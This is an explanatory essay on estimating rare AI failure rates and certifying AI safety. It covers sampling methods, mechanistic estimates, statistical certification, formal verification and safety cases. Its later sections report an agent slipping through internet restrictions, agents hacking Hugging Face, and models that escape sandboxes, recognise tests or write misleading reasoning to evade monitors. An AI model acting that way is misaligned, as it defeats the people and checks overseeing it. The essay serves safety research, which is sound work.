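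Importance sampling generally did best, and all of these methods beat plain sampling. But before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them using a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that on the same benchmark, the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no input that produced the target. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. In a safety test, an estimate of zero is the more dangerous error because a tester could take it to mean that the failure is absent.

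### Reaching a rare event in steps

Multilevel splitting treats a rare event as the last in a chain of more common ones. Suppose every input has a danger score, and the model fails if the score reaches 60. If one input in ten reaches 10, one in ten of those reaches 20, and so on up to 60, the failure rate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. For levels L1, L2, …, LK, where LK is the failure threshold, the formula is

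P(score ≥ LK) = P(score ≥ L1) × P(score ≥ L2, given score ≥ L1) × … × P(score ≥ LK, given score ≥ L(K−1))

A tester might start with 1,000 random inputs and keep the 100 with the highest scores. She copies these until she has 1,000 again and makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that lowers a score below the lowest of the 100 she kept. She repeats the process with the new set. After six rounds she reaches a one-in-a-million event, without ever having more than 1,000 inputs at a time.

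The method assumes that scores rise gradually as inputs get closer to causing a failure. If a chatbot misbehaves only when it reads a secret password, and an almost correct password has no effect, looking for inputs with higher scores won't bring the tester closer to the password.

Small edits to a text can completely change its meaning, so Parulekar and Liu modify the activations just before the output instead. They first fit a probability distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, so that the search favours realistic ones. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, their method was more accurate than QLD for all three models when an estimate ten times too high counted as much as one ten times too low. QLD did better when underestimates counted much more, because it usually overestimates.

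The accuracy of the estimates still varied widely between tokens, with a spread of a factor of 4 to more than 1,000 (0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten). Errors in the reference values explain only a little of this, though they are considerable for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token ranks first only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its "true" probability is uncertain by about half. Some activations the search finds may also not correspond to any text, in which case the method counts failures that no user could cause. Parulekar and Liu present their method as a way to estimate risk and say that it does not certify safety.

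### Rare answers to one question

In those experiments, the inputs were random and the model always gave its top choice. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot that has answered a question harmlessly a million times may still give a harmful answer. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt. They train a copy of the model to fail more often, sample answers from the copy, and weight each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the copy.

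This weight is a product with one factor per token, so small differences compound. If the copy makes each of 50 tokens 20% more likely, it makes the whole answer about 9,100 times as likely. Training therefore has to make failures more common while otherwise keeping the copy close to the original.

Yang and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, using 319 events as rare as one in a billion. Most of the events were the appearance of a certain token somewhere in the answer. Their true probabilities were easy to calculate because a model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step, and the researchers could add these up without waiting for the token to appear.

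For 50-token answers from GPT-2 Small, they tested the method on events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. After training the copy, they needed about 1,100 answers for 95% of the estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Including the computation used to train the copy, the method took about 1/950 as much computation as plain sampling.

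The savings were smaller for events that can happen in more ways. When three words had to appear in a set order, estimating a probability of about six in a million took 1,000 times fewer answers than plain sampling. When three words could appear in any order, estimating a probability of about four in a million took only 200 times fewer. Harmful answers can take far more forms than that. Yang and colleagues cite Angell and colleagues (2026), who used a related method to estimate the probability of harmful answers. For probabilities of around one in 10,000, that method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

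Training the copy also requires a signal that shows how close an answer is to the failure. If the failure is a single token, that token's probability works. For an AI agent that obtains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest a signal based on the delete command, because the failure can't happen without it. If the signal ignores one way to fail, the copy may rarely fail in that way, and most estimates will be too low, as with the odd phrase in the chatbot example. A tester can't detect this from the weights she observes, because they come only from the answers she has drawn.

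### Projecting from the riskiest questions

A question that gets a harmless answer still has some probability of getting a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the question's elicitation probability. A tester who measures it for every test question can see which questions are most likely to get a harmful answer, even if she never sees one.

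Jones and colleagues use the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest one in a larger set of questions. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. For high scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of questions they expect in deployment.

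If the line holds, every tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will shrink by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase.

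| Number of questions | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But according to the forecast, 100,000 questions would probably include one that gets a harmful answer about once every 60 times it is asked.

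To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 questions asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because this took much less computation than sampling and judging many answers. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability in a set of 10,000 to 90,000.

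The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. With 900 questions and a forecast for 90,000, this rose to 86%. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Underestimating in a third of cases is still a serious problem for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release.

CERN's engineers used a similar straight-line fit to estimate the worst remaining joint in the LHC. The estimate seems to have failed because the unmeasured part of the machine differed from the measured part. Jones and colleagues have to assume that the questions in deployment come from the same pool as the test questions, and they consider only attackers who don't adapt their questions to the model's answers. Even without attackers, the rarest questions may not follow the trend. For example, if a secret password makes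 the chatbot misbehave, the scores of ordinary questions contain no sign of it.

### Deducing a failure rate from the weights

ARC, the research centre where Wu and Hilton did their study, wants to use a model's weights to calculate how often it fails, instead of generalising from its outputs. This is called a mechanistic estimate. A developer could then train the model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe, even if nobody had seen the model cause one.

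ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a program classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. Finding one case by plain sampling would take about 10^18 inputs, but about 3 million are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities.

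As with redundant programs, the estimate depends on the three conditions being independent, which no feasible test can establish. If all three actually hold together for one input in a billion, the estimate is a billion times too low. Evidence for independence therefore has to come from understanding how the model works.

ARC's research is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It says that for every type of network, there is a mechanistic estimator that can match sampling. Given the weights and a suitable explanation of their structure, the estimator predicts the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling would with about the same amount of computation. The explanation can't be much longer than the weights themselves. In symbols,

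(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M(x)]

Here M(x) is the network's output on input x, θ is its weights, π is the explanation, and G is the estimator. E is the average over random inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much the outputs differ from one another. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² samples, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs of the network. In ARC's final version, the inequality has to hold on average over random choices of one part of the input, because otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer.

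An estimator that only matches sampling would not be accurate enough for rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, the variance is also about one in a million, and with ε = 0.01 the inequality allows an error of one in 100,000, ten times the failure rate. But ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling when the network is trained, because trained networks have more structure for it to use.

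#### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working definition requires that an estimator never assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour it has seen. Suppose a network takes 20 binary digits as input, which allows about a million possible inputs. An explanation of the network suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count the 100 known cases and keep its estimate of 0 for the rest, giving an average of about 0.0001. It would need an explanation of why the network outputs 1 before it could estimate an average of 1.

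This rule seems unreasonable when the network does always output 1, but it also keeps the estimator from treating a model's good behaviour in tests as evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. That is useful if the model might recognise the tests.

The explanation behind a mechanistic estimate can be as long as the network's weights and just as unreadable, because only a program has to use it. The compact proofs described earlier must allow for the worst case in everything they leave unexplained, while a mechanistic estimate can rest on the unproven assumption that unexplained effects are independent and largely cancel out. This assumption can bring the estimate much closer to the truth than a proven bound, but it can also make the estimate wrong.

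### Results for random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that this approach works for untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP is the plain type of network described at the start. The inputs were random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

The method tracks cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first cumulants are averages, the next describe how much the activations vary, separately and together, and higher ones describe how the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate those of each layer in turn, through to the output.

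For example, suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 2, and the input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The result has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, which makes the average activation 2/√(2π), or about 0.8. If the output multiplies this activation by 3, its average is about 2.4, which we can calculate without running the network on any inputs.

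In a full network, the distributions stop being exact bell curves after the first layer, and the neurons' activations are correlated. Higher cumulants correct for this, but each additional order requires much more computation.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough required error ε, their method takes time proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of neurons per layer. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so their method is faster when the layers are wide enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mainly used ReLU.

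In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. The method compares less favourably on actual running time, but Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

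The method also did well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often an output would exceed a threshold, using about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, where sampling with 5,695 runs would usually have found no such outputs. The method outperformed the alternatives they tried until the probabilities fell to nearly one in 57 million.

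A chatbot lacks most of what makes this calculation possible. It is a transformer with dozens of layers, its inputs are text, and training has adjusted its weights to work together. The method can leave out many of the interactions between neurons in a wide random network because most of those neurons are only weakly correlated, but in a trained network those interactions may produce the behaviour the tester cares about.

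Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the small network stops being random as it learns. They also conjecture, more broadly, that a mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating. If so, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. They call this conjecture bold, and success on random networks is only weak evidence for it.

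### What trained models would require

Nobody can yet prove or refute the matching sampling principle in general, because "mechanistic" has not been defined. A more practical problem for trained models is how to obtain the explanation. ARC plans to run a second algorithm during training to record structure as it forms in the weights. This might take as much computation as the training itself, which ARC considers a small amount if it avoids a catastrophe.

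So far this is mostly a plan. In the June 2026 post about ARC's research, the researcher says that they don't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

ARC researchers think that watching training might reveal what an inspector can't find in the finished weights. One reason is that most cryptographers believe any program can be rewritten so that reading its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were disguised this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless, a problem similar to that of undetectable backdoors.

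A buyer who receives only the finished weights would therefore have to rely on the developer for the explanation. ARC's principle does not require the estimator to check whether an explanation is true. ARC considers this acceptable because the guarantee would cover the algorithm that produces the explanations, on average over training runs. That guarantee would not help a buyer whose developer substitutes a false explanation.

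Real inputs are another obstacle. The calculation for random networks started from an exact formula for the inputs, but nobody has such a formula for what people ask chatbots. ARC would accept using samples to learn what the inputs are like, as long as the analysis of the model stays mechanistic. It argues that training has optimised the model to look good, and possibly to fool people, while nothing has optimised the inputs in that way. This argument is reasonable for requests for homework help, but attackers choose their inputs to make the model fail. ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

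### Why a tiny probability is not absence

If a failure had a probability of 10^−18 per query, a chatbot that answered a billion queries a day would fail about once in 3 million years, which is negligible for most purposes. But all of these methods estimate the probability for inputs or answers drawn from a stated distribution, and it can be very different under another distribution.

In the importance sampling example, the chatbot fails on one question in 5 million in ordinary use but on one in ten in the tester's pool. An attacker can draw questions from a pool like the tester's, and may build it in the same way. Wu and Hilton, for example, adapted the search step of their random walk from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

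An estimate of zero doesn't prove absence either. On the benchmark, importance sampling often returned zero for tokens that had ranked first at least once in the 4.3 billion reference runs. A mechanistic estimate of zero would be no more conclusive, because it would still depend on the assumption that the effects missing from the explanation cancel out.

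## What can be certified when neither method is complete?

A developer who can't rule out a failure can still make a weaker, well-supported claim. She can certify that failures are rare, restrict the system until she can check every remaining case, or combine incomplete evidence into an argument that the system is safe enough.

### Certifying a failure rate

Laws on AI often require an acceptable level of risk without saying what that level is. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying a system in two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which it applies, such as photographs with a certain amount of glare. Then the developer runs a statistical test, and the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is within that limit.

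Levy and Perl compare the first stage to setting a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in return for faster travel. An authority can't determine from measurements how many accidents to accept. Setting the number publicly and in advance also stops a developer from choosing it after seeing the results. According to Levy and Perl, no major jurisdiction has set such a number for AI.

The second stage relies on two existing programs, RoMA and gRoMA. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe how the first one measures a network's response to small random changes in a single input:

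1. Take a photograph and make 1,000 copies, each with small random changes to the pixels.
2. Run the network on every copy and record the highest score it gives to any wrong label.
3. Test whether these scores follow a bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with the formula (x^λ − 1)/λ, where software chooses λ, and test again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often the score would exceed a threshold, such as 0.6.

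In one example, the scores have an average of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the network would confidently mislabel about 4% of such copies.

RoMA can estimate failure rates far below one in 1,000 from only 1,000 copies because it extends a bell curve fitted to their scores. But the highest of 1,000 scores on a bell curve is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and a one-in-a-billion failure is 6 above it. Levy and Katz's test of the curve's shape can't show that the curve holds almost twice as far out as the highest score, so they claim too much when they write that the test guarantees sound results.

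A test of RoMA used 10,000 small photographs in ten categories. Before rescaling, the scores followed a bell curve for fewer than 13% of the photographs. With rescaling, RoMA gave a result for 90%. The rate of confident errors ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats, so a single figure for the whole network would have hidden a large difference between categories.

#### From one photograph to a whole category

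gRoMA averages RoMA's results over many images in a category. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, used 100 images per category and got scores between 99.52% and 99.91%. These figures sound better than they are. The researchers accepted an error of up to five percentage points, so the true failure rate could be above 5%. gRoMA also skips images that the network mislabels before anyone changes them, which it did with 6.3% of its test images. In a car, such an image might show a pedestrian whom the network fails to recognise in perfect conditions.

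To limit the error of the average, gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality. For n random images with scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the true failure rate exceeds the estimate by t or more is at most

e^(−2nt²)

With 100 images and a t of 0.05, this is 61%. Levy and colleagues report a chance of less than 0.16% because they assume the scores lie in a much narrower range, within five standard deviations of their average.

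Levy and Perl point out that a developer can use the inequality to calculate in advance how many images she needs. For a t of one in a billion at 99% confidence, she needs about 2.3 billion billion. With the zero-failure bound, she would need only 4.6 billion.

Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic emergency brake that has to recognise pedestrians, and whose failure rate must not exceed one in a billion per hour. They divide this limit among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. If glare affects 1% of driving hours, a failure rate of 3 in 100 million per hour of glare would use up 30% of the limit. This is a sensible way to plan, but they report no measurements and leave a trial on a real system to future work. They would also have to convert a rate per image into a rate per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour,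 and errors in successive images are probably related.

RoMA has done better at estimating higher failure rates. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared it with a program that calculates the exact rate for small networks. According to Levy and Perl, the results differed by less than 1%, and RoMA took minutes instead of hours. In two tests of a language model reading sentences with random typing errors, RoMA estimated that 94.44% and 93.94% of answers would be unaffected. The true figures, found by trying every possible error, were 94.61% and 93.84%.

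Those estimates had no guarantee, however, because language models' scores often fail the bell-curve test when the text contains typing errors. Levy and Perl suggest certifying a related kind of change for which the scores pass, such as replacing words with similar ones. That certificate wouldn't cover the typing errors that users would still make. It also wouldn't cover changes chosen by an attacker, since RoMA assumes that changes occur at random.

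### How aviation certifies software

Levy and Perl take the limit of one failure in a billion hours from civil aviation, which they argue shows that complex systems can meet measurable limits. Under the ARP 4754 guideline, engineers judge how serious the failure of each aircraft function would be and assign the function a maximum failure rate, which for flight control is one in a billion per hour. A jet engine's manufacturer can calculate the average time between failures and use it to argue that the aircraft is safe.

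Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can test software long enough to confirm such a rate. Developers of aircraft software follow another standard, DO-178, which regulates how they work. They must document development so that an inspector can trace each requirement through the code to the tests. The certificate therefore shows that they followed a demanding process, and the failure rate remains a target for the function the software serves.

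According to Levy and Perl, no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified this way, though that depends on what counts as a software failure. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. The software was following its requirements, which were wrong.

A developer of a neural network can document her training process as carefully as a developer of aircraft software documents his work, but an inspector can't trace a requirement to particular weights. A certified failure rate would therefore have to replace the evidence from the development process, which has never been necessary for aircraft software.

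### Restricting the system

Another option is to limit a system enough that an inspector can check every case. Rounding the inputs made this possible for the drone's collision-avoidance networks. A developer can also restrict the outputs by adding a small program that can block them.

Suppose a neural network controls a pump that gives a patient a painkiller. Every minute, the network proposes a dose of 0 to 10 whole units. A small program records how much the patient has received since the start of the hour. If the proposed dose would bring the total above 20 units, the program blocks it. Otherwise the pump delivers it.

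The program's decision depends only on the total so far, from 0 to 20, and the proposed dose, from 0 to 10, so an inspector can try all 21 × 11 = 231 cases. A correct program blocks the dose in 55 cases and allows it in the other 176, where the new total never exceeds 20. Since the total starts each hour at zero, the program can't allow more than 20 units in any clock hour, whatever the network proposes. Nobody has to inspect the network's weights to establish this, just as CERN's shunts made it unnecessary to know the state of the copper.

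But the pump could deliver 20 units in the last two minutes of one hour and 20 more in the first two minutes of the next. The patient would get 40 units in four minutes, although the program met its specification. The hospital could lower the limit to 10 units per clock hour. Any 60 minutes overlap with at most two clock hours, so the patient would never get more than 20 units in 60 minutes. However, a patient who needs 15 units in one clock hour could no longer get them.

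The check also doesn't establish that 20 units are safe for this patient, that the pump delivers the dose it is told to, or that the patient gets enough. A network that always outputs a dose of zero would never trigger the program. Blocking a dose prevents harm only if giving nothing is safe, which may not be true of a drug that keeps someone alive. Levy and Perl suggest a similar safeguard for cars, which can usually stop, unlike aircraft in flight. A monitor detects conditions outside the certificate, such as extreme weather, and starts a manoeuvre that minimises risk.

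If a chatbot were restricted to 200 prewritten answers, an inspector could read them all and certify that users will never see any other text. But the answer "Yes, that is safe" could still be dangerous if the question was about mixing two cleaning products. To rule that out, the inspector would have to check the answers together with the questions, and restricting the answers does not reduce the number of possible questions. The chatbot would also lose most of its usefulness.

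For an AI agent that can run programs, the restriction may fail, and a list of permitted actions cannot be used to certify anything about actions the agent can take without going through the list. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

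### Guaranteed Safe AI

The check of the pump's program left open whether 20 units are safe. To answer that with a proof, an inspector would need a mathematical description of the patient. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something of this kind for AI in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
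- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the pump, the world model would describe how each dose changes the drug level in the patient's blood, and the specification would set a maximum level. The proof could be probabilistic, showing, for example, that the chance of exceeding the maximum is below one in a million.

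Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to build such a model. Even with complete rules, he argues, the verifier would need very accurate data about the starting conditions, which in the pump example might include how well the patient's kidneys work. Engineers have known about such limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker compares the demands of proposals that depend on modelling biology to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

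A world model can be useful without being complete. For example, it can give a range for how fast patients break down a drug, and the proof can cover the whole range. This works if the true rate lies within the range and the model hasn't left out anything important, such as a second drug that changes the effect of the first, but only evidence about patients can establish that.

Advocates of proof also argue that random tests give no protection against attackers, and they expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes a network that learned to add numbers. A program turned what the network had learned into ordinary code, and the researchers proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. Unlike addition, a harmful answer has no exact definition.

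Proofs can work well for computer chips, where the rules are known. In 2023, engineers reported that they had proved a circuit for dividing numbers correct by splitting the problem into parts, and that the proof took 7.5 hours to run. Yet chip designers still rely on random tests for larger designs. Dickson's objections are therefore strong against guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world, but much weaker against guarantees about a small component, such as the pump's program, whose proof needed no biology. *Formal Verification is Overrated* takes a similar view, and supports using AI to write verified software but not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

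### Safety cases

A hospital deciding whether to use the pump would need more than the proof about the program. It would also need mechanical tests of the pump and medical trials to justify the limit of 20 units. A safety case combines such evidence in one argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries and note that each safety case covers deployment in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so a successful safety case can leave some risk of failure.

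In September 2026, OpenAI applied the idea to training in a post called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The post followed several security incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the post's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They rely on training the model to behave as intended, containing it in a sandbox (a restricted environment), and monitoring it. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz doesn't know whether the plan would be enough, but thinks it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

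OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and organised its protections into four layers, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. How much the layers lower the risk depends on whether they fail independently, as with a chatbot and its filter.

#### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous action in one training run in 1,000. The sandbox fails to stop one attempt in 100, and the monitor misses one attempt in 100. If the two safeguards fail independently, the chance of an undetected escape in any run is

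1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

Now suppose that one attempt in 100 uses a trick that defeats both safeguards, and that both stop every other attempt. In separate tests, each safeguard still fails once in 100 attempts. But they always fail together, so the chance of an undetected escape is one in 100,000, which is 100 times the original estimate. Even if only a tenth of each safeguard's failures had a shared cause, the chance would be about one in a million, ten times the original estimate.

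Doubts about the steps of an argument are easier to combine than the failure rates of safeguards, which an inspector can multiply only if she has evidence that the safeguards are independent. If a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10%, the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the errors are related.

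*Safety Cases* (2024) recommends that developers examine the two kinds of risk in order. They first ask how each subsystem, such as an AI agent or the classifier that monitors it, could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and then how interactions between subsystems could cause one. The second step is meant to catch failures like that of the Mars lander, but developers still have to think of the interaction.

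Some of the measures OpenAI recommends make shared failures less likely. One is to store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter, so that an agent that escapes its sandbox can't also erase the evidence. Another is to hide a model's written reasoning from the programs that grade the model during training. If those programs rewarded reasoning that merely looked good, the model might learn to write misleading reasoning, which would make the monitor less reliable.

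Other shared causes are harder to remove. A model that recognises tests could make both its behaviour and the monitor look better than they are, and a model skilled enough to escape a sandbox may also be better at avoiding detection. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape the sandbox, reach the internet and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

A developer can use similar attempts to test the sandbox and the monitor together. If none of 30,000 independent attempts defeats both, she can say with 95% confidence that both fail on fewer than one such attempt in 10,000. She doesn't need to assume that the sandbox and the monitor fail independently of each other. But the result applies only to attempts like those in the test, and a more capable model may find a trick that none of the tested models found.
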